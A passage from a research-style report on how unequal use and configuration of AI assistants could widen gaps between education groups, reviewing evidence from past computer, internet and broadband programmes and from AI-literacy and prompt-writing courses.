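| All who configure ask for agreement (e = −0.5) | 0.191 | −0.095 |
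| Only less educated users ask for agreement (e = −0.5 for them) | 0.387 | 0.285 |
| Only more educated users ask for agreement (e = −0.5 for them) | 0.147 | −0.285 |
| Default as good as a configured assistant (d = 1.5, e = 0) | 0.401 | 0 |

The levelling value of 1.5 comes from task scores in the Argentine experiment, where Cruces and colleagues found that AI helped less educated people about 1.5 times as much as more educated people. At current rates of use, that advantage removes only a third of the gap. To remove all of it, the default would have to help less educated users about 2.5 times as much as others. If both groups used AI equally, a default that helped less educated users 10% more would cancel the whole effect of configuration. Differences in use therefore matter most today, but the default's benefit to each group would matter most if nearly everyone used AI.

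Some evidence from ordinary life suggests that people who use AI less may gain more from each use. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the browsing records of thousands of people in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. It estimated that people without any college education gained more from each use but were slower to recognise how useful ChatGPT was. Some people who began with a low opinion of it stopped using it, so they never found out that they were wrong. The researchers inferred these gains from people's decisions to use ChatGPT, which show what users valued but not what they learned.

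When people configure assistants to agree with them, the sign of e matters more than the size of c. Suppose that 95% of both groups use AI, and that more educated users ask for criticism while less educated users ask for agreement. The gap is then 0.285, three times its starting value. It would be the same if 30% of users in each group configured their assistants, but a survey that only counted people with custom instructions would show no inequality. If the groups' aims were reversed, the gap would be just as large in the other direction.

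Suppose a company makes its default as good as a configured assistant, so that d rises to 1.5 and e falls to zero. The configuration gap disappears, but the total gap at current use grows from 0.343 to 0.401 because the more educated group has more users who benefit. The less educated group gains 36% and the more educated group 25%, so the ratio of their benefits falls slightly, from 2.4 to 2.2, and the remaining gap depends entirely on u.

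The default can also do harm. *Friend or foe?* (2026), a review from the European Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, concludes that students learn more when they engage constructively with generative AI and can learn less when they accept its output mechanically. In the mathematics trial in Turkey, the ordinary chatbot lowered students' exam scores by 5.4 points and the hint-giving tutor lowered them by about 0.4, so d is −5.4 and e is 5.0. With the starting values of u and c, the more educated group would lose an average of 1.7 points and the less educated group 1.0, because the less educated group uses AI less. If use were 95% in both groups, the more educated group would lose 3.2 points and the less educated group 4.2.

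### How growing use can hide a gap in skill

Suppose that in a few years 70% of the more educated group and 55% of the less educated group use AI. Suppose also that the share of users who configure their assistants has risen from 40% to 60% in the first group and stayed at 20% in the second. With d and e unchanged, the total gap would fall from 0.343 to 0.305, but the part due to configuration would rise from 0.036 to 0.125, or from a tenth of the gap to two fifths.

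Something similar happened with the internet in the Netherlands. *Internet skill levels increase, but gaps widen* (2015) compares annual representative samples of the Dutch population from 2010 to 2013. People became better at operating and navigating the internet, but hardly any better at using it to reach their goals. The skills gap between highly educated people and everyone else grew, even as the gap between people with low and medium education shrank. *Increasing inequalities in what we do online* (van Deursen, van Dijk and ten Klooster, 2014) found that several kinds of online activity became more popular over the same period, while people with more education and income remained prominent in most of the activities likely to improve a person's position in society.

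Statistics on hours of use could even show the gap reversing, as they did for internet use in the Netherlands. *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2014) found that people there with little education spent more of their spare time online than highly educated people did.

### Measurements that would replace the invented values

Five measurements would turn this illustration into an estimate. Each should cover education, age and income groups separately.

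- **How much people use AI (u).** A representative survey could record how often people ask AI for information or advice, and separate pupils from adults who have left education.
- **How many users configure (c).** Researchers could link a representative survey to the chat logs and saved instructions of people who consent.
- **What those users ask for (the sign of e).** The same records would show how many want criticism, teaching, agreement or just a shorter answer.
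- **What the default is worth (d).** An experiment could randomly give people either an unconfigured assistant or only their usual sources for a month, then test their knowledge and calibration without help.
- **What configuring adds (e).** A second experiment could randomly assign either the ordinary default or one with an instruction to challenge doubtful assumptions. The month-long trial proposed earlier, which compares people's own settings with the default, would cover instructions that users write themselves.

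The easiest first step is to analyse existing survey data. Enock and Margetts asked about both tone settings and education, and their anonymised data are public. Their sample included roughly 1,360 weekly users, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points between people with and without degrees.

Researchers have already linked surveys to chat logs. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, donated them and then answered a survey. *Offscript* (2025), which tests whether models follow custom instructions, notes that researchers have paid less attention to how people use these instructions. One study it cites took its examples from Reddit, and people who share their instructions there are unlikely to be typical users.

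The main difficulty is that many people won't donate their chats. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users completed the study and donated their histories, and that 425 of those sent usable histories when contacted again. If people who configure are twice as likely to donate as those who don't, true configuration rates of 40% and 20% would appear as 57% and 33%.

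In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of people who talk to AI characters, participants who donated data had used chatbots for longer and were more likely to be single than those who refused. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which models who donates and adjusts the results accordingly. Its reliability depends on how well the model captures why people refuse.

A survey run by an AI company would avoid much of this problem. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed some users a short survey, linked the answers to their accounts and used automatic labels to analyse their conversations while preserving privacy. If the company added questions about education and income, it could estimate c, at least for people willing to answer a pop-up survey.

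The experiments would need more people than most studies of AI have had. To detect an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, the difference between the two chatbots in Turkey, researchers would need about 500 people in each condition. To detect whether the effect differs by that much between two education groups, they would need almost 4,000 people in total, because comparing two effects is less precise than measuring one.

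## Access and equipment programmes: which ones narrowed earlier divides

In the worked estimate, unequal use accounts for most of the present gap between education groups, so the simplest remedy would be to give the technology to people who lack it. Governments and companies have done this with computers and internet connections since the 1990s, and economists have measured the results. These programmes can narrow gaps in access, in skill and use, or in outcomes such as grades and jobs, but narrowing the gap in access does not guarantee narrowing the others.

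Most evaluations compare poor people who received access or equipment with similar people who did not. They measure a programme's effect on its recipients, but not how far recipients remain behind better-off people. If the programme did not affect better-off people, the gap narrows when recipients benefit and widens when they are made worse off.

### Internet connections for schools

The E-Rate (education rate), which the US Congress created in 1996, helps schools pay for internet service and wiring. In its early years it covered between 20% and 90% of the cost, with the highest rates for schools with the most poor pupils. A tax on long-distance calls funded the programme, at up to $2.25 billion a year.

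In Education Next's *World Wide Wonder?*, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan describe their study of the school internet subsidy in California, the only state with full records of school internet access from before the subsidy. In 1996–97, the most affluent schools had internet access in about half of their classrooms, and the poorest in 8%. By 2000–01, a typical subsidized school had connected 66% of its classrooms, compared with an estimated 40% without the subsidy. The pace of connecting classrooms increased most in the poorest schools, so the gap between rich and poor schools began to close.

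Rural schools hardly responded, perhaps because fast lines were expensive or unavailable in their areas. Districts where at least half the pupils were poor received almost 90% of the money. But the very wealthiest districts received $127 per pupil, seven times as much as districts that were only slightly less wealthy. The wealthiest districts may have found it easier to pay their own share.

Goolsbee and Guryan found no effect of classroom internet connections on test scores in any of six subjects. For a typical district, they could rule out a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, and the estimates were lower after two years than after one. They knew which classrooms were connected but not whether anyone used the internet there. In a 1999 government survey, only a third of teachers said they were well prepared to use computers and the internet.

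Two years may have been too short. A later study of Peruvian schools, cited in *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), found that test scores had risen by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations one year after a school got internet access, and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. Even the largest gain would move a pupil only from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.

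### Computers at home

In 2008, the Romanian government offered poor families vouchers worth 200 euros towards a computer. It had 35,484 vouchers for 52,212 eligible applicants, so it gave them to the families with the lowest monthly income per person, up to a cut-off of 62.58 lei (about $27). Nobody knew the cut-off in advance, so families just above and just below it were much alike, except that only those below it received vouchers. In *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital*, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010) compared these groups to measure the vouchers' effects, using interviews with 3,354 families about a year later.

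A voucher made a family over 50 percentage points more likely to own a computer. Children in these families scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a test of computer skills, and there was some evidence of a similar gain on a test of abstract reasoning. But their grades in mathematics, Romanian and English were about a third of a standard deviation lower, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to the 37th percentile.

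Most of the extra computer time went on games. Children in families with vouchers were 14 percentage points more likely to play computer games every day, but no more likely to use a computer for homework, and they read less for pleasure. The education ministry had offered 530 free lessons for the new computers, but they had to be installed. Only 9% of the families surveyed had any educational software, while 65% had games.

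Where parents had rules about homework, the loss in grades was about half as large and the gain in computer skills remained. Where they had rules about using the computer, the gain in skills was smaller, with no benefit to grades. Parents who set homework rules probably differ from other parents in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

An ordinary survey would have given the opposite impression of how computers affect grades. Among families without vouchers, children with a computer got higher grades than children without one, most likely because the families who bought computers already had children who did well at school.

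A trial in California found that home computers neither harmed nor improved pupils' academic achievement. Fairlie and Robinson (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, recruited 1,123 pupils without a home computer, mostly aged about 12 to 14, from 15 schools. They gave refurbished computers to a randomly chosen half in the autumn and to the other half at the end of the school year. They provided no training because they wanted to measure the effect of the computer alone.

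At the end of the year, 81% of the first group and 26% of the second said they had a computer at home. The first group spent 2.5 hours more per week on a computer, including 0.8 hours on schoolwork, 0.8 on games and 0.6 on social networks. Grades, test scores, attendance and knowledge of computers did not change. The plausible effect on average grades ranged from a loss of 0.10 grade points to a gain of 0.06, compared with a difference of 0.33 between a B and a B+. Unlike in Romania, the effects did not vary with how closely parents supervised their children.

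J-PAL, a research centre specialising in trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests that the two countries differ because computers were less novel to the Californian pupils. Those without a computer at home already used one for about four hours a week, mostly at school, in libraries or with friends. They had less to learn about computers, and a new one may have distracted them less.

### One laptop for every pupil

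One Laptop per Child, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries. Its founders expected children to learn by exploring and working together, and its website included little about what teachers should do. Peru bought more of the laptops than any other country. It paid close to $200 for each one, at a time when it was spending about $438 a year on each primary school pupil.

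Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 209 rural primary schools that the government had randomly chosen to receive laptops with 110 that were not chosen. After about 15 months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in the others. Only about 40% of pupils in the laptop schools had taken a laptop home. Some head teachers kept the laptops at school, perhaps because the government would not replace damaged or stolen ones, and some parents feared having to pay for them.

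The laptops' average effect on mathematics and language scores was 0.003 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of 0.11. Pupils scored slightly higher on tests of general cognitive skills, by 0.11 standard deviations, though this could be due to chance. The laptops held about 200 books, in a region where only a quarter of pupils had more than five at home, yet children read no more than before. Cristia and colleagues point out that the laptops had no software tied to the mathematics and language curriculum, and that teachers received no clear instructions on which activities to use for which lesson.

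*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefits were just slow to arrive. This longer study followed 531 other schools and their pupils until 2019. The programme did not raise test scores, and the results ruled out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations among second-graders. Pupils in the programme were no more likely to finish school or go to university. Some comparison schools received laptops from 2011, which would make any effect look smaller, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the difference in access was largest.

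Four years into the programme, children scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on skill with the programme's laptop model, according to the 2024 version of the study. But they were hardly better at using ordinary computers and no better at using the internet. The possible gain in cognitive skills seen in the first trial did not appear.

Peru's laptop programme is evidence against brief training as well as against equipment alone. Teachers were supposed to attend a 40-hour course on operating the laptops and teaching with them, and those in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training. The training made no measurable difference to their digital skills, and they used computers in class only a little more.

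Free laptops have had better results elsewhere. *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* links an Indian laptop scheme that began in September 2011 to a rise in mathematics scores equal to 2.3% of the average score. But scores hardly rose in 2013, unlike in 2012 and 2014, and the study did not assign laptops at random.

### Cheaper broadband for adults

Subsidized home broadband has a better record on outcomes. In 2011, the American cable company Comcast launched Internet Essentials, a discounted connection for poor families with a child at school. *Wired and Hired* (Zuo, 2021) examined its effect on work. The study compared eligible families with similar families who had no school-age child, before and after the launch, and checked whether the difference between them changed more where Comcast operated than elsewhere. This removes the effect of anything that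 changed equally for all poor families, or for all families with children.

According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Expanding broadband access* (2021), the broadband discount made an eligible person nearly one percentage point more likely to have a job and raised incomes by over 1%. The employment figure includes many eligible families who never signed up, so it probably understates the effect on those who did. For a household that signed up, the benefit was worth about $2,202, over four times the estimated cost of providing the service.

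The US government's Affordable Connectivity Program, launched in January 2022, was much larger. It took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of poor households, or $75 on tribal lands, and reached about 23 million of them on a budget of $14.2 billion. Galperin, Bar and Chavez Penate (2025), in *Can affordable internet increase employment opportunities for low-income workers?*, estimate that it raised the share of eligible people with any internet connection at home by nearly five percentage points, and the share with fast fixed broadband by about one. Around 87% were already online, so a large share of the money probably paid for connections people would have had anyway.

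Employment also improved, especially among women and people with fast connections, and Galperin and colleagues attribute part of this to remote work. They could not see who had enrolled, so they mainly compared people just below and just above the income limit. This provides little evidence about the very poorest, who may have had fewer chances to work from home.

Broadband discounts do not always attract new users. Galperin and colleagues report that Internet Essentials raised broadband adoption by about seven percentage points, but that three similar programmes in California had little effect.

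The money for the federal programme ran out in spring 2024. Before it ended, 41% of recipients said they would keep their service and cut other spending, 36% said they would switch to a cheaper or slower plan, and 13% said they would cancel, according to a presentation from the Dallas Fed. By July, 13% had cancelled and another 12% planned to do so within three months, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. If the July cancellation rate holds for all 23 million households, about 3 million had lost their connection by then. Charter, one of the largest internet providers, lost 154,000 subscribers in one quarter, of whom about 100,000 had reportedly received the discount, according to the Benton Institute's *Low-income homes drop Internet service after Congress kills discount program* (2024).

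Most recipients stayed online, but AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that people delayed other payments and haggled with their providers to keep their service. A subsidy can therefore close a gap in access only while it is funded.

### Sesame Street, and how everyone can gain while a gap grows

The American television programme Sesame Street, first broadcast in 1969, aimed to prepare preschool children for school, particularly those from poor families. It was free, and children needed no skill beyond watching television. Its lessons were also ready to use, unlike the 530 lessons that Romanian parents had to install.

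*Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019) measured the effect of *Sesame Street* by comparing areas that received it on VHF channels, which most sets picked up well, with areas that received it on UHF channels, which had weaker reception. Young children in areas with good reception were later more likely to be in the right school grade for their age. The effect was larger for boys, for Black children and in economically disadvantaged areas. The evidence on how much schooling they eventually completed, their jobs and their earnings was inconclusive.

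*Sesame Street Revisited*, a 1975 study by the psychologist Thomas Cook and colleagues, concluded that the free television programme was probably widening the gap it was meant to close, despite appearing to narrow it. The study reanalysed data from the programme's original evaluation, in which staff had visited some families and encouraged them to watch. Much of the apparent benefit occurred among children who had received this encouragement, and watching without it had smaller effects. The study also based its conclusion on the tendency of children from better-off families to watch more.

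A programme can widen the gap between poor and better-off children even if it teaches poor children faster, because better-off children may watch more of it. Suppose a poor child learns five new words from every ten hours of watching, and a better-off child, who already knows more words, learns four. If the poor child watches for 100 hours and the better-off child for 150, they learn 50 and 60 words, and the gap between them grows by ten words. If both watched for 150 hours, the poor child would learn 75 words and the gap would shrink by 15.

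Kearney and Levine measured whether children were in the right grade for their age, so their results do not settle whether the programme narrowed the gap between poor and better-off children. Their measure shows whether a child has fallen behind, which happens more often to poor children. It would not detect the gain of a better-off child who learned the alphabet a year early but was never likely to repeat a grade. The programme may well have kept poor children from falling behind while widening the gap in what children knew. The first effect probably matters more to a family worried about a child repeating a grade.

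### Equipment without guidance

| Programme | Access | Skill or use | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Rate, California | Gap between rich and poor schools narrowed | Not measured | No gain in test scores within two years |
| Computer vouchers, Romania | Ownership up by over 50 points | Better computer skills, but mostly games | Lower grades |
| Free computers, California | Ownership up by 55 points | More use, no more knowledge of computers | No change |
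| One Laptop per Child, Peru | About one laptop per pupil | Better with that laptop, not online | No gain in tests or years of schooling |
| Internet Essentials | Broadband up by about 7 points | Not measured | Employment up by nearly 1 point |
| Affordable Connectivity Program | Connections up by nearly 5 points | More remote work | Higher employment |
| Sesame Street | Free wherever reception was good | Better-off children watched more | Fewer children behind at school |

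Every programme in the table improved access or offered it free from the start. People then used the technology mostly for what they already wanted to do. Children used it to play, which is why Malamud (2019) sees an important role for parents in supervising their use. Adults who wanted a job, or more hours working from home, could use a connection for that without anyone designing a lesson for them.

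The comparison between children and adults is not entirely fair, because the evaluations measured schoolwork for children and employment for adults. Nobody measured whether broadband made adults better informed, and nobody has followed the Romanian children into work, where their computer skills might have helped them.

The evidence that equipment alone does little for learning is stronger than the evidence that adding guidance would fix this. None of these trials gave everyone the same equipment and randomly varied the guidance. Cueto and colleagues note that technology has raised achievement in developing countries mostly in structured programmes, such as guided after-school sessions. Those sessions also gave pupils extra teaching time, which may account for some of the gain. Whether courses can teach people to use AI well is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

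### Free AI subscriptions

Governments have begun to provide AI in much the same way. In February 2025, Estonia announced AI Leap, a programme to give 20,000 upper secondary pupils access to AI tools from that September and to train 3,000 teachers. Pupils on the academic track were to get access a year before those in vocational schools. In December 2025, El Salvador and xAI announced a plan to bring Grok to more than a million public school pupils over two years. Neither scheme appears to have had an evaluation comparable to the Peruvian trial yet.

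A free subscription to an AI assistant differs from a free computer in two ways. Most people can already use a basic assistant without paying, so a subsidy buys only the difference between the free and paid versions. An assistant also needs less preparation than a laptop. A person can ask it about a tenancy agreement and get an answer at once, without installing anything. In this respect it is closer to Sesame Street. Adults with a practical problem may therefore benefit as the broadband subscribers did.

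The risk to pupils is greater with AI assistants than it was with computers. Romanian children who played computer games did less homework, but an assistant can do the homework for them. In the Turkish trial, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam than pupils who had only their books. A national scheme that gives schools such a chatbot could lower achievement in the schools it is supposed to help. Giving them a tutor with a rule against revealing answers could avoid this.

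Subscriptions are also unlikely to change who configures an assistant. A paid plan may offer more settings and a longer field for instructions, but someone who has never thought of asking an assistant for criticism has no more reason to do so after upgrading. The Peruvian result is also discouraging, because children who became skilled with one device did not become more skilled online.

Whether a government offer of a better model narrows the gap depends on who takes it up. In the starting case of the worked estimate, the gap between more and less educated people is 0.343. Suppose the better model adds 0.2 to the benefit each user gets from the default. If the government offers it to everyone and all current users accept, the gap grows to 0.396, because the more educated group has more users. If only less educated users receive it, the gap shrinks to 0.298. Raising use of the free version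 in the less educated group from 22.3% to 30%, without offering subscriptions to the better model, would reduce the gap further, to 0.258.

The E-Rate reached poor schools largely because it gave them larger subsidies, and AI schemes could likewise vary their subsidies by school or household income. Persuading people to use AI is harder, because lower prices don't address lack of interest, which most Americans who don't use chatbots say is a major reason.

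A scheme also needs lasting funding. At the 2026 price of $20 a month, ChatGPT Plus for a million people would cost $240 million a year, unless the government negotiated a discount. If the funding ended, users would still have the free version, so they would lose less than households that lost their internet connection. But people who had relied on the better model for medical or legal questions might not notice that the answers had become less reliable.

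Estonia's plan to add schools in stages would allow a fair test if researchers recorded what pupils knew before their school joined and compared them with similar pupils whose schools had not yet joined. The researchers would also need to test pupils working without the assistant, report results by parents' education, and read consenting pupils' chats to see what they had asked for. Counting the accounts issued would show only that access had improved, as it did in nearly every earlier programme.

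## Teaching people to use and configure AI

A course for teachers in Peru's laptop programme made no measurable difference to their digital skills. Other courses have done better, including some for older adults and for adults with little money or schooling, who are the most likely to be left behind. The results of these courses suggest what lessons in configuring AI might achieve.

### Courses for older and poorer adults

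*Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* (Wale, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies of programmes that taught digital skills to older people. The review found gains in skills, confidence and use of technology, including among people who were poor, housebound or living in rural areas. But only three of the studies assigned people at random, and the reviewers rated the other 18 as low quality.

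The largest of the three randomized trials involved 300 Americans aged 65 or over who were at risk of social isolation. Half received PRISM, a computer system designed for older people, and the other half received a notebook with similar content. PRISM users were more proficient with computers after both six and twelve months. According to *Testing a digitally administered intervention to increase social participation*, the difference was 1.11 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average PRISM user was more proficient than about 87% of the comparison group. This effect is far larger than most in education, but the participants had hardly used a computer before, and people learn most at the start.

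A later trial suggests that the teaching mattered more than the special software. In *The Benefits of Technology for Engaging Aging Adults*, a new version of PRISM did no more for older people than an ordinary tablet. But the people with ordinary tablets received the help that the researchers thought beginners needed: three days of individual training, good written instructions, easy access to technical help and regular check-in calls. No group received a tablet without this support, so the trial cannot show how much the support contributed.

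A smaller trial, with 97 older people in rural areas, shows why long follow-ups matter. Six months after a three-month programme of individual lessons began, people who had taken it used technology about as much as people who had not. Their use then kept rising faster than the other group's, which a six-month follow-up would have missed.

Lessons have also helped adults with low incomes. In Turin, researchers randomly chose which of 859 poor families with school-age children would receive a tablet, internet access and a course in digital skills. A year later, parents in these families reported much better digital skills than parents in the comparison group, though the tablet may have helped as much as the course. In a Spanish randomized trial described by Hospido, an economist at the Bank of Spain, low-income adults who received digital training said they had become much better at digital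 tasks. Half a year later, social security records showed early signs that they were working more days and had more stable contracts.

Participants in the Spanish trial who engaged little with the programme rated some of their general skills lower afterwards. The researchers suggest that the programme made them aware of what they could not do. If a course makes people better at judging their own skills, their ratings can fall and make it look as if the course harmed those skills. This is another reason to test people instead of asking them to rate themselves.

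Courses that work do not always last. Zuo and Jackson (2025), in *Assessing the Employment Impacts of Digital Upskilling for Low-Tech Adults*, report on a pilot of a free basic computer course in Washington, D.C., and Baltimore. Most of the learners were fairly young, Black and long-term unemployed. The course tripled job rates but did not survive, according to the title of a later RAND article, *This Digital Skills Training Tripled Job Rates. Why Didn't It Survive?* (2025).

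### Who signs up

A voluntary course, like Sesame Street, could widen a gap even if it helps weaker learners more. Suppose a course in configuring AI raises a graduate's score on a skills test by 6 points and anyone else's by 10. If everybody attended, the gap would shrink by 4 points. But if 25% of graduates and 10% of other people enrol, the average rises by 1.5 points among graduates and 1 point among everyone else, so the gap grows by 0.5 points. With these effects, the gap grows whenever graduates are more than 1.67 times as likely as other people to enrol.

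This worry is realistic, since skilled adults tend to seek out more training. *Can Adults Learn Digital Skills in Non-formal and Informal Education?* used a survey of adult skills in 25 countries and found that people who had taken courses or learned informally were better at solving problems with digital tools. It concluded that most of this link arose because better-skilled people chose training, or because of other differences between the groups, but it found some evidence that courses improved older workers' skills.

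Chatbot users in Italy are also more likely than non-users to have had AI training. In a survey by Savoldi and colleagues, 51.2% of users had no AI training of any kind, compared with 76.2% of non-users. Of the non-users, 40.5% either did not know that chatbots existed or could not use them, and 70.2% of this group said that support in understanding and using chatbots would help them start. A course would therefore meet a need expressed by at least 28% of all non-users. Most of the other non-users preferred to avoid chatbots or saw no use for them, and a third of these ruled out ever starting.

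Organisers can reduce the problem by recruiting people through services they already use. Some of the programmes that Wale and colleagues reviewed did this, for example through a service that delivered meals to housebound people. Schools can avoid the problem almost entirely, because pupils have to attend.

### School lessons in checking sources

To decide whether to trust an unfamiliar website, professional fact-checkers usually leave it and search for what others say about it instead of studying it closely. This habit is called lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) trained high school teachers to teach it to students in six one-hour lessons over three months, as part of a government course that the school district required. These students improved significantly more at judging online information than students in matched classes.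 *Lateral reading* (2021) describes similar success with an online course that college students took in their own time.

These lessons are a good model for teaching people to check AI answers. The skill is specific, a teacher can demonstrate it in minutes, and researchers can test it by watching what students do. It is also easy to apply to chatbots, because a fluent answer offers few clues to its reliability and the reader has to check it outside the conversation. But because students use lateral reading after they get an answer, it does not teach them to ask for a different kind of answer.

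### Teaching students to set up a tutor

The closest test of teaching people to configure AI comes from an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught first-year students to write prompts that make an AI assistant act as a tutor (*Bridging GenAI policy and practice*). They divided these prompts into six parts: the AI's role, the learner's level, the problem, what the learner finds difficult, the teaching method, and guardrails (things the AI must not do, such as reveal the solution).

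The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four lessons. The first group got a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor instead of a shortcut. The second read comics in which a student used good prompts. The third read the same stories and chose each of a prompt's six parts from three options. The fourth also wrote each part in their own words and revised it after automated feedback. In the tests, students wrote a prompt to help an imaginary classmate learn, and earned marks for including the six parts. The table shows results for the 431 students who completed every stage.

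| Lesson | Typical time | Before | Right after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 minute | 24% | 32% | 31% |
| Comics with example prompts | 3 minutes | 24% | 64% | 39% |
| Choosing the parts | 11 minutes | 24% | 69% | 40% |
| Choosing and writing the parts | 37 minutes | 23% | 74% | 47% |

More than half of the gain from each of the three longer lessons had disappeared after six weeks. Some of that lost gain may never have been real, because students took the first two tests at home, where they could use a chatbot, and the last one on paper in an exam hall. The last test also had only one question, on a topic the course had not covered, which makes the remaining gains more impressive. The small gain from the reminder is less certain than the others. There was no group without a lesson for comparison, so the students who got the reminder may have improved simply by using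 AI for a semester.

Students forgot some parts of the prompt much faster than others. After reading the comics, they scored 48 percentage points higher than before on giving the AI a role, but only 5 points higher six weeks later. They also lost much of their gain on guardrails, which matters because guardrails are the part most like the Turkish mathematics tutor's rule against revealing answers. They kept more of their gain on describing the learner's level.

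Final exam scores did not differ significantly between the groups, whose averages ranged from 67.2% to 71.0%. The data rule out differences larger than about 7.6 points, so a useful benefit of 3 or 4 points remains possible. Xiao and colleagues tested whether students could write a good prompt, but to learn more, students also had to use such prompts when a deadline was near. All four groups said they had used them more than once a week on average, and students who had taken the longer lessons did not report using them more often than those who had read two sentences.

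Students gained about equally whether or not they considered themselves good at programming, enjoyed thinking hard or came from abroad. This result is mildly encouraging, but everyone in the trial had got into university, and the researchers did not compare students by family income or parents' education.

### Lessons that change how people work with AI

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and why they make mistakes, and practised judging and revising prompts. Two days later, they and pupils from classes that had not taken the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out necessary information.

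Pupils who had taken the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts unchanged, compared with 66.7% in the other classes. When they did use one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They also scored slightly higher on the problems, 11.4 points out of 20 to the other pupils' 10.3.

The workshop also seems to have kept pupils from replacing good prompts with worse ones. Some pupils who did not attend it replaced good suggested prompts, and they scored about 4 points lower on those problems than on ones where they kept the good prompt. Workshop pupils who rewrote good prompts had no such drop. Telling people to "write your own prompt" may therefore do harm unless they also learn what a prompt needs.

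Clerc and colleagues assigned classes by timetable, not at random, and left out 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, that could explain part of the difference in scores. They collected no information on family background. They cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not make pupils rely less on ChatGPT's wrong answers, so the effect of such lessons probably depends on how much pupils practise.

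Ten minutes of training can help people who have been reluctant to use AI. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly divided 164 law students taking a practice-style legal exam into three groups. One had no AI, one could use a language model, and one could use it after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41% and raised grades by 0.27 points, about a third of the way from one letter grade to the next. Students who had the model without training did no better than students with no AI. Most of the benefit seems to have come from more students using the model rather than from students using it better, though Chen and Bao could not precisely separate the two effects.

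In *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle*, Google reports a similar effect from its UK training pilots. A few hours of training doubled daily use of AI among the 1,700 participants, use stayed high months later, and the gap in use for older women narrowed considerably. Google benefits when more people use AI, and people who use it often don't necessarily use it well. But in the worked estimate, unequal use accounted for about nine tenths of the present gap between education groups, so just persuading people to start using AI could narrow that gap more than teaching them to write better instructions.

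Training can also be too rigid. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a Microsoft team gave 388 employees of a large American retailer the same AI tool. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using it together produced fewer and worse documents than pairs left to work as they liked. Other employees learned to treat the AI as a partner in thinking instead of a tool for producing text, much as people do when they ask it for criticism. Quality rose among the best of their documents.

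### Whether weaker learners gain more

Improvement appeared only among the best documents, which suggests that teaching people to think with AI may mainly help those who already do good work. Other trials suggest the opposite. For instance, the conceptual roadmap that Anand and Idan gave some of their students appeared to help the less competent ones most. None of these trials compared people with different levels of schooling.

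A study of AI lessons for older adults, *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), found that the people who knew least at the start tended to gain most. The participant with the lowest first score, 1.64, improved by 2.18 points, while one of the highest scorers, with 3.91, got slightly worse. But we would expect this pattern even if the lessons had no effect, because test scores depend partly on luck. People with the lowest scores have usually had bad luck as well as little knowledge, and their luck tends to be better on the next test. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate this effect, called regression to the mean, from real catching up.

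The best trial among people with less schooling measured only what they intended to do. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) studied 592 Australian ChatGPT users who had not been to university. Some watched a short animation about which health questions are risky to ask, some saw the same advice as images, and some saw neither. All then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health matters, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try").

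For risky questions, such as whether symptoms called for a doctor's visit, the average was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the comparison group. For safer ones, such as what a blood test measures, the three groups gave almost the same answers. The lesson therefore made people selective rather than generally suspicious. It also worked about equally well across ages and levels of health literacy. Plain lessons can evidently reach people without degrees, but this one taught them when to avoid ChatGPT and did not teach them how to get better answers from it.

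General lessons about AI may not teach people to resist flattery or persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who learned about AI by playing the part of a language model scored higher on an AI literacy scale than people who had not (an average of 55.2 versus 51.4). The largest difference was in their understanding of data, but they scored no better than the comparison group on recognising when AI is trying to persuade them. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), people who took AI training did better on quizzes after each unit but not on two broader AI literacy tests. The groups were small, with 13 people in the first, so the tests could have missed a real improvement.

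### What the Italian survey can show

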